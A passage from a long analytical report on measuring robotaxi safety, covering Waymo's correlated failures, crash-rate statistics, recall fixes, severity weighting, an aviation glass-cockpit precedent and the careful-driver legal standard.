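Cars can also fail together when their software makes no mistake. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes around the city, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day.

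Waymo explained the stoppage three days later. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as California law requires of human drivers. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car also sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it had interpreted the scene correctly, and the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars waited for answers while traffic collected behind them. Waymo's explanation did not include the number of stopped cars, so the 7,000 crossings can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

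A small staff can serve a large fleet only because the cars normally need help at different times. Suppose ten assistants handle questions about traffic signals and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary evening they get five a minute and no car waits. If an outage raises the number to 30 a minute, one and a half times what the staff can handle, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant.

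Each car's request was sensible on its own, and waiting at a dark light is cautious. The harm came from many cars doing this at once, so repeated tests of one car at one dark signal would never reveal it.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages across an area so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. It also planned to revise its emergency procedures and work more closely with first responders. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and said it was adapting them to its current size. Fewer requests would shorten the queues but give people fewer chances to catch a misread signal. Hiring enough assistants for the busiest hour would shorten the queues without removing those checks, but most of the assistants would be idle the rest of the time.

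### Why the margins of error may be too narrow

Correlated failure also affects how much we can conclude from a crash record, because the usual margin of error for a crash count assumes that crashes are independent. Under that assumption, the standard deviation is the square root of the count. Waymo had 183 injury crashes through June 2026, so the standard deviation would be about 13.5, and the 95 percent range for chance variation would be about 156 to 210.

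If crashes come in groups, the count varies more, because one event adds several crashes. The standard deviation is then the square root of the sum of the squared group sizes. The 13 freeway entries of April and May came in groups of one, five and seven, so the squares add up to 75 and the standard deviation is 8.7. Treating the entries as unrelated would give 3.6. The 13 entries therefore give about as much information as two or three independent ones.

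The same correction can be applied to Waymo's injury crashes. The human benchmark for the same distance was 1,024 crashes, which is taken as exact in the table.

| If Waymo's injury crashes came | 95 percent range for the count | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 156 to 210 | 80 to 85 percent |
| In groups of three | 137 to 229 | 78 to 87 percent |
| In groups of ten | 99 to 267 | 74 to 90 percent |

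Even if crashes came in groups of ten, far larger than any group in the crash record, Waymo's cars would have about a quarter of the human rate at worst. Most of the injury crashes were probably close to independent, since many involved another driver running into the robotaxi, and those drivers don't share software. Correcting for grouping matters much more for small counts of one specific failure, such as entering closed lanes.

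Even a wider margin can't account for a shared fault that has not yet occurred. Suppose a fault occurs once every five years on average and causes 200 injury crashes in one night. It would add 40 crashes a year to the long-run average, but a five-year record would have a 37 percent chance of including none of them. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At 200 million miles a year and Waymo's current crash rate, they would have about 134 injury crashes a year, compared with 754 for human drivers over the same distance. The hidden fault would raise Waymo's total to 174 and shrink its reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers from 82 percent to 77 percent.

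The fault would have to cause about 3,100 injury crashes every five years to wipe out the advantage, equivalent to more than two thirds of the current fleet crashing in a single episode. No event like that is on record. It is not impossible, though, because the whole fleet takes its software from one source, whereas no single mistake could make two thirds of a city's human drivers crash.

### Old miles and new software

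Companies update their software often, and each release drives slightly differently from the versions that produced the earlier safety record. In August 2025, for example, Waymo released software that led its cars to drive on while school buses were still stopped. The millions of miles driven before that release had not revealed the problem.

At Waymo's pace in early 2026, a software release that stays in use for six weeks covers about 23 million miles. At the current rate, the cars would have about 16 injury crashes over that distance, give or take eight by chance. If the release doubled the crash rate, the increase would probably be noticeable. If it raised the rate by 25 percent, it would add about four crashes, too few to distinguish from chance.

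Serious injuries are even harder to judge. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, and at that rate its fleet would average about a quarter of a crash in six weeks. A release that quadrupled the risk would still have roughly a one in three chance of finishing its six weeks without a serious crash. Waymo would have replaced the release before it had driven enough miles to reveal the increase.

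Miles driven on earlier releases are still useful evidence, because most of the software, sensors and streets stay the same from one release to the next. Statisticians sometimes include such data but give it less weight. If the 248 million older miles count at a tenth of their value, they add the equivalent of about 25 million to the 23 million new ones, for 48 million in total. But somebody has to choose the weight, and the company knows much more than outsiders about how much changed between releases.

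The discount can be mild for injury crashes overall, since Waymo's advantage over human drivers has barely changed across many releases, but it should be severe for one narrow behavior. The school bus fault caused no known collisions, so the injury rate could stay the same while the cars drove worse around children.

Old safety evidence can also become less useful when a company sends the same software to new places. The June recall covers cars built as far back as March 2022, but the first construction-zone entry that Waymo listed came in April 2026, five months after it began offering freeway rides to the public. Miles driven on city streets are weak evidence of how a car will treat a closed freeway ramp. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and the entries caused no crashes, so the construction-zone fault has no effect on the comparison's headline figures.

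Human drivers change too, as they age or buy new phones, but the crash rate across millions of them changes slowly, so last year's rate is a good guide to this year's. A fleet's crash rate can rise or fall in a week.

### Does one fix reach every car?

Every remedy in the table reached all the affected cars in under a month, while General Motors' braking recall was still unfinished after two years.

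| Fault | Vehicles recalled | Time to reach the fleet | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, 2023 | 444 | 23 days | No later recall for the same fault |
| School buses, 2025 | 3,067 | 12 days | Cars kept passing buses, though less often in Austin |
| Flooded roads, 2026 | 3,791 | Same day, by restricting where cars drove | Further problems, according to Koopman |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 days | At least 11 more entries in October and November |

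There is better evidence that fixes are fast than that they work. After the June recall, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had responded to problems with floods, school buses and construction zones by applying a quick fix and continuing to drive, and that further incidents followed each time. Koopman also said Waymo should have investigated the first construction-zone entry on April 11 instead of waiting for five more, and asked why anyone should trust the next fix.

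Koopman's timeline is accurate for the construction zones, and the autumn entries strengthened the argument. But Koopman chose the three cases because their fixes had failed. When a fix works, there are no further incidents to report, as seems to have happened with the towed pickup. It is therefore fair to conclude only that quick fixes have failed often enough that Waymo should not treat one as proof that a problem is solved.

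The effect of the June update is uncertain. Waymo's cars made 13 known entries in the 38 days to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days to November 9, nearly the same pace. The fleet had grown by about 16 percent in between, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Without the freeway mileage for each period, outsiders can't tell whether the risk per mile fell, stayed level or rose.

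The press accounts of the November recall mention no entries between the return to freeways in late June and October 1. Those fourteen weeks don't establish success, because a shared fault can stay hidden until the cars meet the situation that triggers it. The five months of public freeway service before April had also looked uneventful.

A company can limit the damage by trying new software on a few cars first, but this works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If Waymo had run its autumn software on only 5 percent of the fleet, the expected number of entries over those 40 days would have been about 0.55, with at least a 58 percent chance of none. Waymo's August 2025 release was dated almost a month before the company deployed it widely, and the school bus fault was not discovered in that time.

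Shared software makes it easier to stop other cars from repeating the first car's mistake. A driver who mistakenly enters a closed ramp can't warn the next thousand drivers, but an operator could close that ramp to its whole fleet within minutes, before it understood the cause. That would not have prevented the first entry in Phoenix on April 19, but it could have kept the other four cars out if they came to the same closure later that day.

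## How can safety be compared when two systems make different errors?

The operator of a self-driving fleet can close a ramp to all its vehicles within minutes, but the fleet can also repeat one mistake on thousands of streets. Human drivers have neither this advantage nor this weakness, and a crash rate doesn't measure either one. Comparing a fleet with human drivers therefore means comparing different kinds of errors, and the evaluator's choice of method can determine which looks safer. The methods that assume the least often can't show which is safer, while those that always give an answer depend on judgments that crash data can't supply.

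### Fewer crashes in every category

Dominance needs the fewest assumptions. If r(k, s) is a driver's rate of crashes of type k and severity s, driver B dominates driver A when

r_B(k, s) ≤ r_A(k, s) for every type k and severity s,

and B is strictly better in at least one category. Nobody then has to decide how many broken arms equal a death, or whether hitting a cyclist is worse than hitting a wall, because B has no more of anything.

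A weaker version assumes only that a more severe crash is worse than a less severe one. The evaluator counts the crashes that caused any injury or worse, then serious injury or worse, then death. If B has no more crashes than A in any of these counts, B can't have the higher total harm under any set of weights that rises with severity. Waymo reports "serious injury or worse" instead of serious injuries alone for a similar reason. If evaluators counted only nonfatal serious injuries, a system would look very safe even if nearly all its bad crashes were fatal.

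Waymo's record comes close to dominance. Through June 2026 it had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in every type it lists. Its figures for crashes in which any airbag deployed are less uniform:

| Crash type | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 241 | 12 | 95% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 57 | 34 | 41% fewer |
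| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | 100% fewer |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 30 | 19 | Not statistically significant |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 23 | 3 | 87% fewer |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | Not statistically significant |
| Others | 9 | 2 | 79% fewer |

Waymo's vehicles had nine head-on crashes, against 13 expected at the human rate, so their true rate could be anywhere from two thirds below the human rate to about a third above it. Head-on crashes are uncommon but unusually deadly. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) gives national figures for police-reported crashes in which a car or other light vehicle made the critical move. Crashes between vehicles traveling in opposite directions make up about 2 percent of that total, and about 3.2 percent of these opposite-direction crashes kill someone. Waymo's counts don't show who crossed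 the center line, so other drivers may have caused all nine.

When crash counts are small, it is hard to show that a machine is at least as safe as people in every type of crash, even when this is true. Suppose a machine is twice as safe as people in each of ten crash types, and people would have four crashes of each type over the distance driven. The machine would still have a 42 percent probability of more than four crashes in at least one type.

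The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the crashes. Waymo easily passes on front-to-rear injury crashes as a group. But if an evaluator separately counted crashes in which a car had braked for something that wasn't there, a handful of them could make Waymo worse than human drivers in that category, because people rarely make that mistake. A coarse division hides a new failure mode in a larger total, but with a fine enough division, a system with a new failure mode could never dominate human drivers, even if it prevented 99 percent of deaths.

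### How many injuries equal a death?

When neither driver dominates, an evaluator can give each outcome a weight and add up the harm:

H = Σ w_s × n_s,

where n_s is the number of outcomes of severity s over a fixed distance and w_s is the weight of one such outcome. In this invented example, a minor injury has a weight of 1, a serious injury counts as ten minor ones, and a death has an unknown weight d.

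| Outcome per 100 million miles | Driver A | Driver B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries | 300 | 100 | 1 |
| Serious injuries | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 | d |
| Total harm | 500 + d | 200 + 2d | |

Suppose that over the same distance, driver A causes 500 minor injuries and one death, while driver B causes 200 minor injuries and two deaths. If a death is as bad as d minor injuries, B causes less harm only if 200 + 2d is smaller than 500 + d, which means that d is below 300. People who agree on the crash record can therefore disagree about which driver is safer. Someone who thinks a death is as bad as 200 minor injuries should prefer B, and someone who puts it at 1,000 should prefer A.

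The break-even value depends on the weight given to serious injuries. If a serious injury counts as five minor ones, the break-even value falls to 250, and if a serious injury counts as 50, the value rises to 700. An evaluator who doesn't want to choose the weights can publish the break-even value and let readers decide whether their own weight is above or below it.

Weighting also puts the most emphasis on the least certain figure, the number of deaths. In the example, the comparison depends on whether B had two deaths or one, and a difference of one death over 100 million miles can easily arise by chance. With one death, B would have done at least as well as A on every measure and better on at least one.

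A weighted total doesn't show who was hurt. B's two deaths might both be pedestrians and A's one death a passenger. A common requirement is that a self-driving car be safer than a human driver, which engineers call a positive risk balance. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that evaluators usually check only deaths, and should also consider major and minor injuries and whether the car shifts risk onto pedestrians or cyclists.

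Official safety targets rarely specify how much weight to give each kind of risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that safety criteria use different units, such as deaths per year or severe accidents per year, and that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving debated how to weigh different kinds of risk.

The choice of weights matters little for Waymo's published record. Its cars had about 180 crashes with only lesser injuries, compared with an expected 966, and three with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. Even if all three had been fatal, Waymo would have been close to the three or so deaths expected at the national rate, with far fewer other injury crashes. Waymo leaves a crash out of the serious category while it waits for the police report, so the count of three could rise.

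The public data would not support a finer calculation that weighs people instead of crashes. That would require the number of people hurt at each level of severity, but federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that hurts one person looks the same as one that hurts five. Some state databases don't record these numbers either.

### The same mix of situations

Crash rates also depend on where a driver goes. To remove that difference, an evaluator can calculate each driver's rate in each situation and average the rates over one common mix:

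R = Σ q_m × r_m,

where r_m is the crash rate in situation m and q_m is the share of miles that the common mix gives to that situation. Statisticians call this standardization. It assumes that the evaluator has listed the situations that matter and that the rate within each one would stay the same if the driver met it more often.

In an invented example, a self-driving system has 1 crash per million miles on ordinary roads and 200 in work zones, while human drivers have 4 and 8.

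| Share of miles in work zones | Machine, crashes per million miles | People, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 2% | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 3% | 7.0 | 4.1 |

If w is the share of miles in work zones, the machine's rate is 1 + 199w and the human rate is 4 + 4w. The two rates are equal when w is 3/195, or about 1.5 percent, and the machine is safer overall only when w is below that.

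The choice of the common mix can therefore reverse the result. Suppose the operator keeps the machine out of most work zones, so that they make up 0.2 percent of its miles but 3 percent of human miles. On the machine's mix, its crash rate is 65 percent lower than the human rate. On the human mix, it is 69 percent higher. The first figure measures the effect of the service as it runs now, and the second predicts the effect if the machine took over all human driving.

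Waymo's published comparison weights the human benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive. This is the right way to judge the present service, but it can't predict the effect of replacing all human driving. For example, the five areas in Waymo's figures get almost no snow, so the comparison includes almost no driving in snow, by Waymo's cars or by people.

A standardized average also hides the problem that most needs fixing. When work zones make up 1 percent of driving, the machine in the example looks about a quarter safer than people overall, although it is 25 times as dangerous as they are in work zones. A regulator who saw the separate rates could let the machine drive but keep it out of work zones.

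The separate rates are hard to get, because each situation has few miles and fewer crashes. Insurers have an old way of handling this, called credibility. They estimate the rate for a small group by combining its own record with the average of similar groups:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate,

where Z runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the amount of data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies a version of this to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, with separate allowances for the city and the software version. Each city's own record got a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of every estimate came from elsewhere. This stops a few unlucky crashes from making a city look dangerous, but it can also hide a city that really is.

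The paper also estimates which cities are alike from their road layouts, population and past crashes, so that an insurer could set a rate for a city with no robotaxi record. According to its calculations, this refinement would have a measurable benefit only if robotaxis were operating in about a dozen cities.

### A precedent from light aircraft

Aviation has already faced this problem. In the early 2000s, makers of small airplanes replaced round dials with computer screens, known as glass cockpits. The NTSB compared single-engine piston airplanes built with each kind of display between 2002 and 2006 and tracked their accidents through 2008.

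NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration, reports that airplanes with cockpit screens had a lower overall accident rate but a higher fatal accident rate. The accident counts support this description, but the comparison changes with the denominator used to calculate the rates. The airplane numbers here come from Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement*, and the accident counts come from Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*.

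| Measure | Screens | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes in the study | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Accidents per 1,000 airplanes | 23 | 50 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 airplanes | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 31% | 16% |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | About 3.7 | About 3.7 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

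Airplanes with screens had less than half as many accidents per airplane as those with dials, and slightly fewer fatal ones. But they flew fewer hours each, and many of them probably entered service later and had less time to have accidents. Per flight hour, the total accident rates were almost the same. Plane & Pilot gives 3.71 for screens and 3.77 for dials, while Trescott reverses the two figures. The fatal accident rate per hour was more than twice as high with screens, but it is based on few accidents, so its margin of error is wide.

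The airplanes with screens were less safe per hour flown under any plausible weighting of accidents by severity. They had about 0.6 more fatal accidents per 100,000 hours and at most about 0.7 fewer nonfatal ones, so they would be safer only if a fatal accident counted for little more than a nonfatal one.

It is harder to tell whether the screens were responsible. Flying schools tended to use the airplanes with dials, for short flights in good weather. Their accidents happened more often during takeoff and landing, when speeds are low and people tend to survive. Owners of the airplanes with screens took longer trips and spent more time in cloud, where accidents are deadlier. According to the magazine Aviation Safety, the manufacturers' association objected that the study hadn't compared similar flights. The association added that the screens themselves had encouraged pilots to make longer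 flights.

Standardization would answer the first objection, and the NTSB's breakdown partly standardizes the comparison. The two groups had equally low fatal accident rates on instructional flights. The airplanes with screens had a higher rate on personal and business flights, and also by day, by night, in clear weather and in cloud. The mix of flights therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, though trips could still have differed within each category. The pilots with screens were also more experienced on average, which should have lowered their rate.

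The second objection is harder to answer, because standardization would remove an effect that the screens may have caused. If better instruments lead pilots to fly through worse weather, a comparison that holds the weather constant leaves out the resulting deaths. A per-hour or per-mile rate likewise leaves out any increase in travel. Waymo argues that its service would raise total crashes only if it increased overall driving by more than 80 percent. At its current injury crash rate the margin is much wider, since the cars would have to drive more than five times as many miles as the people they replaced to have as many injury crashes.

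A later study by the pilots' association AOPA covered about 20,000 airplanes built from 1996 to 2010. According to Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says*, it also found no overall safety gain, and more accidents during takeoffs, landings and go-arounds in the newer airplanes with screens. The NTSB had found the opposite pattern for takeoffs and landings, so the accident types associated with a new technology can vary with the sample studied.

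### The worst nights

Dominance, weighted totals and standardized rates all rely on averages, which treat one error a night for 100 nights as equal to 100 errors in a single night. Expected shortfall, which banks use to measure possible trading losses, is the average over only the worst periods:

ES = total harm in the worst share p of periods ÷ the number of those periods.

An evaluator has to choose what share of periods to average, such as the worst 1 percent, and how long each period is, such as a night. In the earlier hypothetical case, two fleets each average one dangerous error a night, but one makes its errors independently and the other makes 100 at once on one night in 100. Over the worst 1 percent of nights, the first fleet averages 4.4 errors and the second averages 100. Dominance and weighted totals would rate the two fleets as equal if applied to their annual figures.

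Because expected shortfall leaves out everything except the worst periods, it is useful only alongside an average. A fleet that made exactly four errors every night would score 4, slightly better than the independent fleet's 4.4, even though it made four times as many errors in total.

A safety measure based on the worst 1 percent of nights depends most on the events with the least data. Five years contain about 1,826 nights, so the worst 1 percent is about 18 of them. A fault that occurs on average once every five years may appear in that record once, twice or not at all. Simulations can fill part of the gap, but only for emergencies that people anticipate, such as a citywide power cut.

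The period must be measured in time or distance, not in crashes. If B in the severity example had one death instead of two, it would have as many deaths as A and fewer injuries, but deaths would make up 0.9 percent of its casualties, compared with 0.3 percent of A's. Preventing mostly minor crashes raises the average severity of those that remain, so a score based on the worst 1 percent of crashes would be worse for the safer driver.

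### Why deaths take so many miles

Comparing deaths avoids most of the weighting problem, but fatal crashes are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

Their simplest case assumes that nobody dies. If the true rate is p deaths per mile, the chance of n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, the cars must drive far enough for that chance to fall to 5 percent:

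n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is almost exactly 3/p.

Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have had to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's mileage has made that assumption out of date. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance falls to 252 million miles, and Waymo had driven 271.3 million by June 2026. But 252 million miles is enough only if nobody has died in a crash involving Waymo's cars. One death raises the requirement to about 400 million miles, two to 530 million, and three to 650 million.

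Cars that do have fatal crashes need many more miles, particularly if they are only a little safer than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a system 20 percent safer would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of proving it. Their formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²,

where h is the human death rate per mile and λ is the machine's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent and the 0.842 sets the chance of success at 80 percent.

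The formula treats the number of deaths as if it followed a bell curve. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this is inaccurate when there are few crashes, a flaw it also finds in calculations by Mobileye and Volvo. Kalra and Paddock themselves limit the approximation to cases with more than about 30 events. Repeating the calculation with the 2024 death rate and with exact probabilities for small counts shows where the objection matters:

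| True reduction in deaths | Miles by RAND's formula | Miles by exact calculation | Years left after June 2026, at 200 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4 billion | About 12 billion | About 59 |
| 50% | 1.0 billion | 1.6 billion | About 7 |
| 80% | 0.16 billion | 0.53 billion | About 1.3 |

The correction makes little difference to RAND's main example, but it triples the distance needed to test a system as safe as Waymo's appears to be from its injury record. Even so, Waymo could have a meaningful result on deaths by late 2027 if its death rate is as far below the human rate as its injury rate is. If its cars prevent only a fifth of deaths, proving that from mileage will take decades.

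The human death rate also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, with a jump from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic. Across that range, the distance that must be driven without a death for the comparison falls from about 270 million miles to about 220 million. City streets may need a different benchmark.

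### Evidence that needs fewer miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. That is still true, since Waymo drove most of its miles while carrying the public. Evaluators who want an earlier answer can count more common events, such as serious injuries, instead of deaths. This works only if deaths fall roughly in step with injuries, and the airplanes with screens show that they may not.

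Another approach is to simulate the software in reconstructions of fatal human crashes. Waymo did this for crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test whether the software would repeat human errors. They can't reveal deaths from errors that only the software makes, because those errors don't occur in human crashes.

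*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that outsiders could run without seeing a company's code. One half resembles a driving exam, with set maneuvers at several levels of difficulty. The other half estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic, using a form of standardization that takes ordinary traffic recorded on real roads as the common mix.

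The researchers avoid simulating billions of uneventful miles by making dangerous moments far more frequent than in real life and then correcting for the difference. If the simulation makes aggressive cut-ins 1,000 times as common, each crash that results from one counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is accurate only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones, and only for the dangers the simulation contains, which probably would not include a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

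### Failures nobody has seen

The formula for mileage without a death also applies to any other failure. If a particular failure has never occurred in n miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile, at 95 percent confidence. For Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that limit is 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the US road death rate. At that limit, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would have about two such failures a year.

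The relevant n is the distance driven in situations where the failure can happen. If a tenth of one percent of Waymo's miles were near stopped school buses, n would be 271,000, and a failure not yet seen there could occur up to 11 times per million such miles. Each software release also resets n, at least in part. If a new release has driven 23 million miles without a fatal crash, its fatal crash rate is probably below 13 per 100 million miles, but that limit is 11 times the human death rate. Since cars that share software can fail together, the real upper limits are higher than 3/n.

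The rule covers only one type of failure, chosen in advance. It doesn't limit the combined rate of all the types that haven't happened yet, which can be much higher. Koopman and Wagner make the same point about rare events in general.

In the earlier example of 1,000 kinds of rare event, a fleet would not have met about 370 of them after 10 million miles. If its cars would fail in every one of those, the unseen failures would together occur about once every 27,000 miles. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating this rate from the fleet's record. The rate of new kinds of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven. In the example, about 370 kinds will have occurred exactly once, so the estimate matches the actual rate.

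Waymo could make this calculation from its internal logs. If its engineers had found 40 kinds of error exactly once in the past 100 million miles, they should expect a new kind about every 2.5 million miles, or slightly more than once a week at its current pace of driving. Outsiders can't, because recall reports cover only the failures that became safety defects.

### What evaluators use now

Evaluators rely mostly on the first and third of these approaches, comparing separate crash categories and adjusting for location.

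| Method | Closest current use | Data an evaluator would need | What is missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Waymo and IIHS compare rates by crash type and by severity | Crashes and miles for both drivers, defined in the same way | Mileage from operators other than Waymo; freeway comparisons |
| Severity weights | Waymo and IIHS list severities separately and assign no weights | People hurt at each level, who they were, and agreed weights | The number of people hurt in each crash |
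| Standardized rates | Waymo adjusts for location; Liu and colleagues simulate common traffic | Miles and crashes in each situation, for both drivers | Human mileage by hour, weather and work zone |
| Expected shortfall | Neither Waymo nor IIHS reports it | Harm per night or per event over many years | Operators' logs of fleet-wide failures |

The adjustment for location is the best documented. Waymo publishes its own miles and those of human drivers for small areas of each city, so outside researchers can repeat the calculation or compare the two on a different mix of areas. Waymo's published rate is an average over past software versions, because each version has too few miles to report separately.

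Operators already know how many miles their cars drive in work zones, near school buses, in rain and late at night, so they could easily produce some of the missing data. Human mileage in these situations is harder to get, because the states publish only annual averages. Until someone measures it, evaluators could still compare a fleet's crash rates across situations. If a fleet crashes 50 times as often per mile in one situation as elsewhere, the operator has a reason to restrict its cars there, whatever the human rate is.

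Koopman and Wagner recommend using near misses as evidence about severe but rare failures, as airlines do when they investigate near misses without waiting for a crash. A Waymo car that enters a closed freeway lane and leaves without hitting anyone is a near miss. The public knows of 24 such events, but not how many miles the cars drove on freeways, how close they came to a worker, or how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

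## Does it matter that a careful person would not have made the error?

Waymo's vehicles are known to have entered closed freeway lanes 24 times. Nobody was hurt, so these entries don't add to an injury count. But a careful driver would have stayed out, and the vehicles exposed people working behind the cones to a risk they had not agreed to. Whether the entries count against the fleet depends on whether we judge a driver by total harm, by each act, or by who is put in danger.

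### Counting only the total harm

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the case for judging by total harm in 2017, in *The Enemy of Good*. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people on US roads every year.
2. A death is equally bad whether a person or a machine causes it.
3. Cars slightly safer than the average driver would prevent some of these deaths, and developers could go on improving them after release.
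4. Waiting for nearly perfect cars therefore costs lives.

Kalra and Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the conditions they tried over the short term, and in all of them over the long term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

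Suppose, as an invented example, that human drivers kill 40,000 people a year. Self-driving cars start out 10 percent safer, improve by 5 percentage points a year until they are 90 percent safer, and take over another 2 percent of driving each year after release. If they are released now, they prevent about 302,000 deaths in 30 years. If regulators hold them back until they are 75 percent safer, they start in year 14 and prevent about 110,000 in the same 30 years. Only 36,000 of the additional deaths occur during the 13 years of waiting. The rest occur later, because the delayed fleet is still small when its cars are safest.

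The example assumes that early crashes don't turn people against self-driving cars. Koopman warns in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the first death clearly caused by a Waymo car could threaten the company's existence, and perhaps the industry's. In the example, waiting would save more lives only if such a backlash cut the early fleet's growth to about a third of the planned pace.

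RAND's question is also partly out of date. Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. That reduction falls between RAND's two higher thresholds, although RAND counted deaths rather than injury crashes. Few people now argue about whether such a fleet should exist. The harder question is whether a good average safety record excuses a fault the company knows about and could avoid.

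Someone who counts only total harm might well have supported Waymo's refusal to stop driving during Austin's school bus hours. Those hours are about a quarter of the week, so stopping would have cut the 200 cars' driving by some 50,000 miles a week. Human drivers covering those miles at the Austin benchmark rate would have caused one extra injury crash about every seven weeks. The cars were illegally passing 1.5 buses a week, so stopping them would have reduced total harm only if at least one pass in 11 hurt a child, or one in 110 if a child's injury counts as ten ordinary ones. Human drivers illegally pass buses about 38 million times a year. At one injury per 110 passes, they would hurt about 345,000 children annually, which is clearly far more than they do.

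This calculation doesn't justify leaving the fault in place. Koopman suggested steering the cars around scheduled bus stops. That would have lost very few miles of driving, so a person who counted only total harm should have preferred it to either stopping the cars or carrying on as before.

### Judging each act by a careful driver

Koopman argues that people should apply the test of "better than a human driver" to each crash, not only to the average. Everyone who drives owes others the care that a careful and competent person would take, and a good record doesn't cancel that duty. For example, ten years without a crash doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light. Koopman holds that a computer that replaces the driver takes over the same duty, so a crash that a careful driver would have avoided breaches that duty even if the fleet rarely crashes.

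Negligence law has long compared people's conduct with that of a careful person. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on encoding traffic rules in software, quotes an English judgment of 1856 that defines negligence as doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not do, or failing to do what a reasonable man would. Carelessness is a state of mind, and software has no mental states. The paper therefore looks at performance instead, on the grounds that when a machine does a person's job, people can reasonably expect the level of safety that a person would provide.

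Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses similar words in a different way. It requires the government to write safety principles under which authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher bar than the average driver. But the Act applies this standard to the vehicles' overall safety and doesn't require each maneuver to meet it, so a regulator could still use averages to check compliance. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) shortens the standard to "at least as good as human drivers", which leaves out "careful and competent". According to the review, it is too early to judge the Act until the government has written the detailed rules.

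No driver would pass a test that required every act to be careful. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year will do something careless every week, even if it drives better than any person. If each lapse disqualified it, people with worse records would drive those miles instead. A reader of Koopman's post on the school bus cases made this point and added that almost everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day.

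We can use the careful-driver standard to decide who pays for a crash and what has to change afterwards, without having to use it to decide who may drive. Courts hold good drivers liable for single careless acts without taking them off the road, and states suspend licenses only after serious or repeated offenses. Koopman proposes something like a points system for fleets, because a person who had illegally passed dozens of school buses would probably have lost their license.

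A fair points system would have to define what counts as one driver. Waymo's Austin fleet covers about as many miles as 900 private cars, so its 25 tickets shouldn't be treated like 25 tickets for one person. But the cars share software, so 25 tickets for one uncorrected fault are better evidence of how the next car will drive than 25 tickets spread over 900 unrelated drivers. Regulators could count ordinary errors per mile and add points when a known fault recurs after the company has announced a fix.

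### How engineers model the careful driver

Applying this standard requires working out what a careful driver would have done. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes being careful, which means noticing a risk in good time, from being competent, which means handling the car well once the danger is there.

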